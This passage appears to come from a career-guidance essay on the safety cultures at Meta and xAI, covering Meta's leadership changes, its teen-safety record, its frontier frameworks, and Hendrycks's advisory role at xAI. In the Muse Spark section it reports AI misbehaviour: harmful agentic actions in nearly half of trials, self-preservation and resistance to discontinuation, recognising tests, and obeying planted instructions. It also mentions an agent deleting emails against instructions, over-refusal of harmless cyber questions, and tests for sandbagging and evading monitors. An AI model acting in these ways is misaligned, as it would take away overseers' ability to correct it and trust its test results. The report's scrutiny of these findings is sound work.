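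LeCun told Wired that he didn't think it made sense to regulate AI research and development (Mixerish reprints the passage). Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047 and other measures. As an open developer, Meta had its own reasons to oppose that bill, so it is hard to tell whether LeCun changed the company's position or gave it a respected scientific advocate. If the latter, he lent Meta credibility in an unusual way, as a famous scientist reassuring the public that there was little to guard against.

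The safety research he encouraged was mostly on his own architecture. Meta's products in those years ran on language models, so even if that research had fully succeeded, it would have done little to make the systems people were using safer. His public statements give little indication of how he treated colleagues who worried more than he did, so an applicant at the time would have had to ask the people who worked with him.

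### How he lost his authority in 2025

Zuckerberg replaced Meta's AI leadership because its models disappointed him. Llama 4 had a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and Zuckerberg says he was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4". He began asking people outside the company for advice, including Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that two days after a 44-minute call, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo about what he would do in his place. Its first principle was that a small number of exceptionally talented people matter more than a large team, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch.

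In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's chief AI officer. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. The next month Zuckerberg appointed Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create GPT-4 at OpenAI, as chief scientist of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun kept his title and the older research lab, but Wang and Zhao now led the work Zuckerberg cared about most. They were building language models, which LeCun thought would not lead to human-level AI.

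In November 2025 LeCun announced he was leaving Meta to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which builds world models. In June 2026 Meta appointed Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor known for her work on computer security, as vice-president of AI research. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song wants agents to be "economically valuable".

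Meta replaced a leader who denied catastrophic risk with one who affirms it, but almost by accident. The company was looking for someone who could build better models, and none of this was a dispute about catastrophic risk.

### What Wang, Zhao and Zuckerberg say about the danger

Before he joined Meta, Wang wrote a detailed account of the danger with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, treats AI mainly as a national security problem. It argues that no great power will let a rival gain complete dominance through AI, and that each will threaten to sabotage its rivals' most dangerous projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also urges governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from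 terrorists. It warns that people could lose control if AI systems began to do AI research by themselves, with each generation building the next.

That warning has become his main public theme. According to 格隆汇's *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026), he said in September 2026 that alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue what people want, was central to Meta's promise of AI for everyone and had to keep pace with fast-growing capabilities. On 22 November, after the Riemann proof, he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly be able to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). He also attacked the fatalism of colleagues who treat superintelligence as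 inevitable, and said that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI".

Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, answered that elected officials should stop the companies from doing that. Wang replied that he was proud of Meta's safety efforts. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang pointed to the company's decision to delay its Muse model for months, and to Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to serve customers instead of self-improving AI.

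A delay is the most persuasive evidence a company can offer if a safety finding caused it, but Wang's short reply does not establish that one did. The commitment on computing power is weaker evidence. A company with billions of users would use most of its computing power to serve them anyway, and a small share of Meta's resources is still enormous. Meta expects capital investments of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely for AI, and a tenth of that would be about $14 billion. Wang did not say what "unconstrained" self-improvement would be, or which constraints Meta accepts.

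Zhao has given applicants much less evidence of his views. When he became chief scientist, he wrote that he looked forward to building artificial superintelligence "and aligning it to empower people", in a post that VentureBeat quotes. He recognises alignment as part of the job, but one sentence in a celebratory announcement cannot show how much he would sacrifice for it. His view matters because he reports directly to Zuckerberg, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*.

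Zuckerberg sounds much less worried than Wang. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he said that people should take the challenges of superintelligence very seriously, but found it "surprising" that so many AI developers talk of doom. He called balance of power "the foundation of safety", arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no company or government can use it to dominate the rest. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss.

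Concentrated power is a real danger, and AI companies that ask to be trusted with sole control of superintelligence deserve LeCun's suspicion. But spreading a technology widely protects people against a tyrant much better than against the technology itself. If a model has a hidden flaw, giving the model to billions of people spreads the flaw too. It also lets more people misuse the model, which is why Wang and his co-authors wanted to restrict access to the most capable ones. Meta's new open model, Muse Glimmer, runs on a personal computer and is probably too weak to raise that problem acutely, though a stronger successor might.

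Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a more direct criticism. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and that Aguirre asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable. The balance-of-power argument does not answer that question.

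Zuckerberg did promise one formal check by Meta's independent board, which would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This could let safety staff appeal product managers' decisions to the board. If he meant the company's board of directors, however, its independence is limited, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace its members. In the same essay, he argued that a policy that slowed American model releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead. He was writing about government policy, but a safety researcher who wants to postpone a launch by a month should expect to hear the same argument.

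### Whether the new leaders make Meta a better place to join

LeCun's departure removed a famous critic of the researcher's beliefs, but Zuckerberg still decides what Meta releases, as he did before 2025. Anyone who turned Meta down because of LeCun's posts probably overestimated how much his opinions affected its products, and anyone who would accept a job there because of Wang's posts may be making the same mistake.

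Still, Wang is an improvement for her. She would not have to persuade him that a model could escape human control, so she could start by asking what Meta should do about it. She can also quote his public statements back to him. If Meta's spending on self-improving AI rose sharply, for instance, she could ask how that fitted with what he wrote in November.

She would also face heavier commercial pressure. At the end of 2025, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeatedly took Wang aside to tell him that the next model had to be good and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A chief AI officer who has heard that several times may find it very difficult to postpone a launch, even if he believes everything he says about losing control.

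The change also makes her reputation more useful to the company. A safety hire could do little to make Meta look careful while its best-known scientist was ridiculing the danger. Now that Wang says Meta is "investing more in safety every day", each respected recruit makes that claim more believable. More people who share her concerns will presumably apply too, so it matters less whether she or the next candidate takes the post.

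If, in the earlier formula, the harm from added credibility (*c*) was 0.1 under LeCun and the share of the benefit that a replacement would not deliver (*q*) was 0.8, she needed a 2.5 per cent chance of gaining leverage. If *c* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5 under Wang, with the other values unchanged, she needs a 10 per cent chance. The numbers are invented, but they show that a more sympathetic boss does not automatically make the job a better choice. Wang would have to make her about four times as likely to change decisions for the case for joining to be as strong as it was under LeCun.

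Whether Wang can do that depends on what happens when he and Zuckerberg disagree. Before accepting, she could ask Wang whether he has the authority to hold back a model that Zuckerberg wants to launch, and whether he has ever used that authority.

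## Safety staff at Meta

Zuckerberg had safety staff long before Meta built chatbots, and some of them have described what happened when they asked him to change a product. The fullest accounts come from people who worked on "integrity", Facebook's term for fighting abuse and manipulation, and on the well-being of Instagram's users. They dealt with bullying and harassment, which were already happening and fairly easy to count, so they should have found it easier to persuade him than a researcher warning about hypothetical mass death or loss of control would.

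### Arturo Béjar's two spells at the company

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's Protect & Care group, which covered security, user support and child safety, until 2015. He had the kind of access that most safety researchers want. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), which he submitted to a United States Senate subcommittee, he says he reported to the chief technology officer and reviewed his products with Zuckerberg and other executives every six months.

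His group built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening to them, what they felt and how strongly, and then offered specific help. At first, 11 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions about bullying and harassment. The group rewrote the questions with teenagers' help, and eventually 82 per cent completed a longer version that covered more problems. The group also learned that well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported did not break any company rule, so deleting forbidden content could not solve most of them.

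After leaving, Béjar returned in 2019 as an independent consultant to Instagram's well-being team because his teenage daughter and her friends kept receiving unwanted sexual advances on social media. He found that almost all of his group's work was gone, including the tools for bullied teenagers, and that nobody on the new team knew it had existed. He describes his new colleagues as talented and motivated, so the company still had people who cared. A researcher who gets a safeguard adopted at Meta therefore has reason to ask who will keep it in place after she leaves.

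The Instagram team measured harm through a recurring user survey called BEEF, short for Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, which asked roughly 238,000 people what had happened to them in the previous week, according to The Record. Meta's public statements relied instead on "prevalence", which is approximately the share of viewed content that breaks the company's rules. The survey captures harms that prevalence misses, such as a girl receiving a sexual message that breaks no rule.

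On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other senior leaders. Fortune (2023) notes that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked thousands of internal documents, was testifying to Congress the same day. Béjar wrote that 51 per cent of users said they had a bad experience every week, that 1 per cent of those people reported the content, and that 2 per cent of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 had a bad experience in a given week, 51 reported it and one got the content removed.

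The figures for 13- to 15-year-olds were worse in some ways. In the previous seven days, 21.8 per cent had been bullied and 24.4 per cent had received unwanted advances. Researchers at the company later revised the second figure to 13 per cent, which is still a very large number of children each week. The revision is a reason for some caution about the other figures, since all of them depend on what users remember and how they understand the question.

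Béjar says that Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter but proposed nothing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not reply, and Béjar could not recall him ever failing to reply before. Two years later, Béjar still could not find a way for teenagers to mark a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

Béjar told the Associated Press that executives knew about the harm and about "very doable" remedies and "chose not to do them" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Meta answered at the time that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families. Both statements could be true, since Meta could have added many tools and still left out the one Béjar asked for. His evidence is good on what he measured and whom he told, because he recorded both in emails at the time, and government investigators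 later subpoenaed him about them. It is weaker on the leaders' motives for doing nothing, which he could only infer.

Béjar thinks the choice of metric explains much of it. Once Meta adopts a metric, he says, employees have concrete incentives to improve it, and the metric determines how many people work on a problem, so a harm that nobody at the company measures gets no staff. He therefore wanted the law to make companies publish how many teenagers receive unwanted advances each quarter, alongside their financial results. Senator Richard Blumenthal cited his testimony as a reason to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on platforms' duties to children, which the Senate passed in July 2024 but the House did not. Two months after that vote, Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts with tighter default limits on who could message them. This was close to what Béjar had wanted, but it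 came three years after his email, when dozens of states were suing the company.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

Meta set up a Responsible AI team in 2019 to find problems in how the company trained and used its models, such as unrepresentative training data. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had disbanded the team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the people who moved would still work on it.

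A reasonable argument for that arrangement is that an engineer in the product group sees a design while it is still easy to change, whereas a central team may learn about it a week before launch. The old team also had little power. Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy, that it had to negotiate at length with other groups over its proposals, and that layoffs had greatly reduced it. But breaking it up removed the manager whose main job was to object. A safety specialist in a product group usually reports to somebody whose success depends on shipping the product.

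The team worked mainly on unfairness and similar harms, so its end is weak evidence of how Meta treated catastrophic risk at the time. In early 2024, the company had no published policy on catastrophic risk.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

In May 2024, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Companies that signed promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the Paris summit.

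The framework covered two kinds of danger. Under cybersecurity, it listed automated break-ins to well-defended corporate networks, automated discovery and use of software flaws before defenders could fix them, and fraud large enough to cause widespread economic damage. Under chemical and biological weapons, it listed giving known weapons of medium impact to people with little skill, giving high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and helping skilled groups develop new ones. For each outcome, it gave one or more "threat scenarios" describing how an attacker might use a model to bring it about.

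Meta would test each advanced model against the scenarios and assign it one of three levels:

- **Moderate.** The model gives an attacker no significant help, and Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant help but does not make a scenario possible. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent this in the planned use. Meta stops development.

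The third level contained the document's most demanding promise, but Meta defined the level so narrowly that a model could hardly reach it. The model had to uniquely enable a scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival's model could give a terrorist the same help, Meta's would not count as critical, however dangerous it was, so a company whose models trail the leaders might never have to stop.

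Even a model that reached the critical level could later drop to the high level. Meta would pause its development and look for other obstacles that an attacker would still face. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again. This is sensible if the first scenario really was incomplete. But it also means that Meta would revise its rules just when a valuable model had failed to meet them, and the people revising them would know what the model needed to pass.

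Meta also left out loss of control. It said it was concentrating on the most urgent outcomes rather than "a wide range of theoretical risks". Zuckerberg had described deception by AI as a theoretical risk the year before. Meta touched on the subject only briefly, when it mentioned that deception might spoil test results and that automated AI research might make a model more capable.

Other criticisms apply to the whole industry. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Meta and four competitors in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. They focused on Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they considered those frameworks stronger. They found that all five companies list and guard against the dangers they can foresee, but don't estimate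 the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. They also found that none adequately allows for tests that miss an ability the model has. Meta, for instance, wrote that thresholds "prompt particular measures" without adding that this happens only if the tests detect that a model has crossed one.

Collman and colleagues also want companies to estimate the probability of disaster, as NASA does for its missions. NASA can draw on records of engine and component failures, while a probability of human extinction from AI would be mostly guesswork. They accept this but argue that publishing a guess at least gives critics something to dispute. Their point about missed abilities is harder to rebut, and it doesn't depend on their pessimism about superintelligence. A safety researcher at Meta could have acted on it without stopping any work, by reporting how often the tests missed an ability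 that later turned up in use.

### The chatbot rules that Reuters revealed

Six months later, a much more ordinary failure showed how little that framework covered. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had deliberately chosen where to set the limit.

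According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. This weakens the argument that a company becomes safer simply by employing people responsible for preventing harm. An approval process can turn one person's doubtful judgement into company policy when each reviewer assumes that another has considered the effect on children.

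Other staff did object to romantic chatbots. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its lawsuit against Meta. In early 2024, child-safety staff had warned against companions that could take part in sexual role-play involving minors. Employees also wrote that they had pushed for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that managers had told them Zuckerberg had decided against it. Meta replied that the state was choosing documents selectively. Plaintiffs do choose their exhibits, and the full record might show more concessions. But the messages fit Béjar's experience, in which staff identified a problem, proposed a feasible remedy and failed to persuade the chief executive.

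After Reuters asked about the romantic passages, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, which it called erroneous. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. By the end of August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in October it announced the parental controls its staff had wanted. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. The press and the prosecutors achieved more in five months than the child-safety staff had in about a year and a half. They could act quickly partly because employees had written down their objections.

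### Who does the work now

Meta's current safety staff belong to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the most visible of them is Summer Yue. She was vice-president of research at Scale AI and followed Wang to Meta in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). The digest misspells her name, but better evidence supports its account of her role. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists her as the contact for the teams that wrote it, which cover preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment and AI security. Press reports in February 2026 about an AI agent that deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions called her the lab's director of alignment.

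Meta's policy gives its main safety duties to a Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the chief AI officer, Wang. Yue is very probably that director, but the company's documents give only the job title.

Felix Binder, a member of the lab's alignment team, describes his work on the website of MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. He studies what he calls model psychology and character. He wants to intervene early in training, before later stages shape the model for particular tasks, so that good values survive those stages. Outside researchers could hardly do this on a leading company's model, because they can't change its early training. Binder also considers what people might owe to the models. His account is good evidence that Meta lets at least some of its staff pursue research with no obvious commercial purpose. But he was describing his interests to prospective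 trainees, so he had no reason to discuss whether anyone had ever delayed a launch.

Other safety jobs are closer to the product. Meta's *AI Research Scientist* advertisement for the Safety Alignment team describes a job building safety training data, fine-tuning models to follow the company's policies and keeping up with "evolving global standards". This work is useful, but a researcher who wants to study loss of control should check which of the two kinds of job she is being offered.

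Meta has already lost one group of specialists. In June 2026 the lab hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that made tools for testing and guarding AI agents, and other members of its team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, would report to Nat Friedman, a senior executive at the lab, and that the third, Sanmi Koyejo, would report to the head of Meta's older research lab. Under that plan, none of them would have reported to the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta and Virtue AI had parted by 2 October, according to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), and a Meta spokesperson said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". That explanation could cover a dispute about safety, money or almost anything else. Meta had just described the safety of its agents as "foundational", but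 the arrangement ended after little more than three months.

### What the 2026 framework changed

The new leaders replaced the old policy within a year of arriving. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026, the day before the company described its testing of Muse Spark, the lab's first model. Two changes made the policy stricter. The main standard for a high or critical rating is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, so Meta can no longer excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's would help an attacker just as much. The framework also now covers any new model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, or that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The earlier version defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, which might have excluded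 nearly everything Meta made.

A third change looks like a retreat. Meta's instruction for a model rated critical was "Stop" and is now "Develop with Mitigations", and its instruction for a model rated high went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". For the high level, the change is mostly in wording, because the old rules already allowed release once safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. The change for the critical level is more substantial. Meta still promises to continue development only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But a model can be rated critical because its risk "cannot be mitigated" in the planned use, and following the new rule literally would then require Meta to mitigate a risk it had just found impossible to mitigate. Meta also says development may proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without saying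 what level is acceptable. The old rule was clearer and would have been easier for an employee to quote to a manager.

Loss of control is now a third risk area. Meta defines it as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, with no feasible way to regain it. Since nobody can list every way that might end badly, the framework concentrates on testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, two safeguards that would have to fail first.

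The tests have two stages. Staff first check for three basic abilities: whether a model can reliably finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, deliberately perform differently on a test when someone sets it up to do so, and pursue a secret side task without getting noticeably worse at its main one. A model that can do any of these goes on to harder tests of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or recognise a monitoring system and evade or disable it without being caught. This is a considerable improvement on a policy that did not mention the subject, and it is fairly specific about which results would be worrying.

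The power to act on bad news is less clear. Wang and the director assign the risk level. One passage lets either of them demand more tests, require more safeguards or approve a launch, and another makes every launch subject to Wang's approval. Neither settles whether he may launch a model over the director's objection. Wang also runs the group that builds the models, so the executive with the most to gain from a launch has the final say over it. A safety director who reports to him can make it harder for him to overrule her by putting her objection in writing, but she probably can't block a launch on her own authority.

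Wang must also ensure that the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work. The framework gives no figure, so an applicant would have to ask. A protocol that Meta was still developing will let employees report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation. But all reports will go to Wang and the director as well as to internal governance staff. An employee who thinks Wang himself has broken the rules might prefer to report to someone Wang does not supervise.

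### How Meta tested Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model to go through the new process. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model's biological and chemical risk high because of its skill in those fields. It was substantially better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta then trained it to refuse dangerous requests, added filters and monitoring for persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to moderate. Meta rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower from the start, largely because the model was not very capable in those areas.

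Meta published its results next to those of three rivals, and for some of the tests the framework gives an example of what the company will accept:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta's example limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% | At least 80% |
| Stays honest under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% | At least 40% |
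| Acts harmfully as an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% | At most 50% |
| Obeys an attacker's planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | None |

The biology result is impressive, although the comparison somewhat favours Meta. Meta tested its complete product, with every filter on, against rival models accessed through APIs, which may lack the filters in those companies' apps.

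The third row should worry a safety researcher most. Muse Spark took harmful actions in nearly half of the trials, and Meta reports that in controlled settings it showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being discontinued. Two rivals never acted harmfully on the same test, so models at this level can avoid the behaviour. Muse Spark passed because the limit is 50 per cent. Meta published that limit after it had begun testing versions of the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's score influenced the limit. Both loss-of-control limits in the table are close to the worst model's score, whereas two of the three rivals would have failed to meet the biology limit. The staff who set these limits were apparently able to insist on a demanding standard for weapons but not for the model's own misbehaviour, or perhaps they considered the misbehaviour less urgent while Muse Spark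 could do so little on its own.

The other difficulty is that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, an independent group that studies deception by AI, told Meta that it had never seen a higher rate of this. In Meta's own checks, the model's output said that it might be in a test in 19.8 per cent of samples from public tests and 2.0 per cent of samples from internal ones. A follow-up found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous abilities or was decisive for the launch. Meta concedes that a model good enough at deception could make the whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

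The testing also used PropensityBench, a tool from the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Yue and Wang both came from Scale AI, so they may well have known the tool before they joined. A new safety employee can often help most quickly by bringing an existing test to a company that has not been using it.

Meta also published reports on later releases. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several copies of the model reason together before answering, and reports the same risk levels. In July the company released Muse Spark 1.1, and Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as wanting "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes interviews with the model before and during its use, and a section on whether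 the model acknowledges its earlier misbehaviour.

*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that by September Meta had also launched an AI assistant and a family of open models. Both launches weaken the reassurance in the original report. Meta presented Muse Spark's poor defence against planted instructions as a baseline for the future, because its product could not yet act through users' connected accounts. It also assumed that attackers would have no copy of the model to retrain, which is not true of an open model. The framework requires tougher tests for open models, including retraining them to bring out dangerous abilities. An applicant should ask to see the results of those tests and whether anyone argued for holding a model back.

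### What staff changed and what outsiders changed

Law and international pressure best explain why Meta has a framework. It wrote the first version to keep a promise made at a summit. Several additions to the second version closely resemble the requirements of SB 53, the California AI transparency law that had taken effect three months earlier. These include the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the reports on internal use and the protection for whistleblowers. Meta would presumably have adopted them whoever ran its safety team. The tests did not come from the law, though, and a company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a document that contains little detail.

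The contents of the Muse Spark report look much more like the work of Meta's staff. No law made Meta interview the model about its training, or publish a table in which the model behaves harmfully 47.7 per cent of the time and two competitors score zero. Meta's public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), promises to say where evaluations "fell short" but mentions neither that score nor Apollo's finding. The researchers evidently had more control over the technical report than over the announcement.

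Competition also had some influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already published long reports with their models, and Meta was trying to recruit from them. In December 2025 Meta was the only one of five American companies that had not answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, as Kulp reported. It answered the next one. New staff may have argued for the change, or the company may have grown tired of being the exception.

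Safety staff have also obtained at least one set of safeguards that made the product worse for some users. With all its safeguards on, the fast version of Meta's assistant refused 30.3 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11.0 per cent for Muse Spark alone. A company that cared only about pleasing users would have loosened those filters before launch. But few people who use Facebook or Instagram ask about cybersecurity, so the refusals affected few of them. Béjar and the child-safety staff asked for changes to features that millions of teenagers used every day, and they had to wait for lawsuits and press coverage to put pressure on Meta.

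## Dan Hendrycks as safety adviser to xAI

Dan Hendrycks tried to influence xAI from outside the company. He became its safety adviser when Musk launched it in July 2023, while keeping his job as director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. He took almost no money and apparently held the post until November 2026. Because he is one of the best-known people in AI safety, he had about as good a chance as any outside adviser of changing the company, and also of making it look more careful than it was.

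### How he got the post and why he took it

In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Around then, the press reported that Musk was planning an AI company, and the centre warned in a newsletter Hendrycks edited that this would probably intensify competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, to ask how the company meant to approach safety, and Time reports that the exchange led to his recruitment. He first met Musk late in the interviews and brought up competitive pressure at that meeting. He says Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race." Nothing suggests that xAI slowed down as a result.

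xAI paid him $1 a year. He held no shares, in order to avoid conflicts of interest, and by his own account he turned down about $20 million worth of them.

Hendrycks never withdrew the newsletter's warning. He told Time that competitive pressures were still the largest risk factor, and that he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with them. Meanwhile, he expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a "top-tier" company with or without him, and he preferred to advise it. He also thought the companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction" from a coming military arms race, which he gave an 80 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. That belief may make him less concerned than other people would be about associating with a particular company.

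He was right that refusing would not have stopped Musk, but several people interested in AI safety doubted in online discussions at the time that xAI would act on his advice. They pointed out that only one member of xAI's founding team was listed as a signatory of the extinction statement, and that control over money, computers and staff matters far more than a title. They also worried that politicians might suspect the centre of lobbying for Musk, and that if xAI mainly wanted safetywashing, help from such a prominent organisation would make matters worse. One critic asked whether Hendrycks had considered advising the company privately. That would have given him a similar chance to persuade Musk without lending xAI his name, although a public adviser can at least threaten to resign publicly.

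The answer to the critics was that xAI would probably have had no safety adviser without Hendrycks. The earlier formula gives a rough test of this argument. An adviser hardly speeds the company up, so *a* is about 0, but a famous one lends it considerable credibility, so *c* might be 1. If nobody else would have taken the post, *q* is 1, and with *b* at 10 he needs a 10 per cent chance of leverage. But an adviser without any staff may be able to do only a fifth as much good as an employee, which would lower *b* to 2 and raise the chance he needs to 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the lack of a replacement seems a poor justification for taking a role with little power.

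### What he may have changed

The best candidate is Musk's support for SB 1047. Hendrycks played a big role in drafting the bill, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. In late August 2024, days before the legislature's final votes, Musk posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

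Musk was backing a law that his adviser had helped write and that could have applied to xAI. But he had asked for regulatory oversight of AI nine years before he hired Hendrycks, and VentureBeat credits him with helping to persuade AI leaders to sign the extinction statement. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and had little reason to mind a law that burdened it. Neither man seems to have said publicly that Hendrycks changed Musk's mind. Hendrycks may well have answered Musk's questions about the bill, which could have mattered if Musk found the decision close, but that is a guess. Even if Hendrycks did persuade Musk to back the bill, there is no evidence that this influence extended to how xAI trained or released Grok.

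xAI's own safety documents show weaker signs of Hendrycks's influence. He sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, race dynamics, organisational risks and rogue AI agents, according to the Wikipedia article *Dan Hendrycks*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers malicious use and loss of control but leaves out race dynamics and organisational risks, the two categories that concern how companies behave. The resemblance proves little, because other developers use similar headings and a document about testing a model would naturally leave out race dynamics.

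The choice of tests is slightly better evidence. xAI measured Grok 4's honesty with MASK and its knowledge relevant to weapons with the WMDP benchmark, and Hendrycks helped write both. But Meta uses MASK too, perhaps because Scale AI, Wang's old company, helped develop it, because Hendrycks and Wang know each other, or simply because it is public and convenient. That last reason could also explain why xAI uses it.

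xAI also had legal reasons to publish a safety framework. xAI (2025) updated its current one on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and states in it that it complies with that law. SB 53 came from Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also sponsored SB 1047, and it kept some of the vetoed bill's ideas. Hendrycks may therefore have done more to shape xAI's paperwork by helping to write a bill that failed than by advising the company for three years.

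Musk has also influenced Hendrycks's work. Hendrycks has said that he got the idea for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, from a conversation in which Musk complained that existing tests were too easy. He developed it with Scale AI. Scientific American reports that when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk and his team talked about the model's performance on this test, where it scored 25.4 per cent without tools. Hendrycks's test thus helped xAI advertise Grok's capabilities at a launch where the company published nothing about the model's safety.

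No public record appears to show that Hendrycks brought a safety specialist into xAI or delayed a launch. He may have prevented mistakes in private, but outsiders can give him only a little credit for that, given how poorly xAI scored on safety while he advised it.

### What his name did for the company

xAI benefited from the appointment almost at once. When Musk announced the company it had no product and no published safety policy, but its website did name Hendrycks as an adviser. Fortune (2023) took this as a hint of Musk's concern about the technology. VentureBeat went further and called the appointment the clearest sign yet that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and now xAI were bringing ideas about existential risk to the mainstream public. Three of those companies had research records on which a reader could judge them. xAI had Musk's past statements and an adviser on $1 a year.

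Some people quoted in the same article were unimpressed, including Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, who thought talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". Hiring Hendrycks would only have made a company look worse to him. The gain in credibility was probably limited to people who already took catastrophic risk seriously.

His title also appeared outside xAI. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page for an AI conference hosted by Singapore's government, introduces him as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" before mentioning his centre. Hendrycks benefited from the association too. When he became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, for $12 a year, Goldman suggested that his closeness to Musk might help Scale with the incoming Trump administration.

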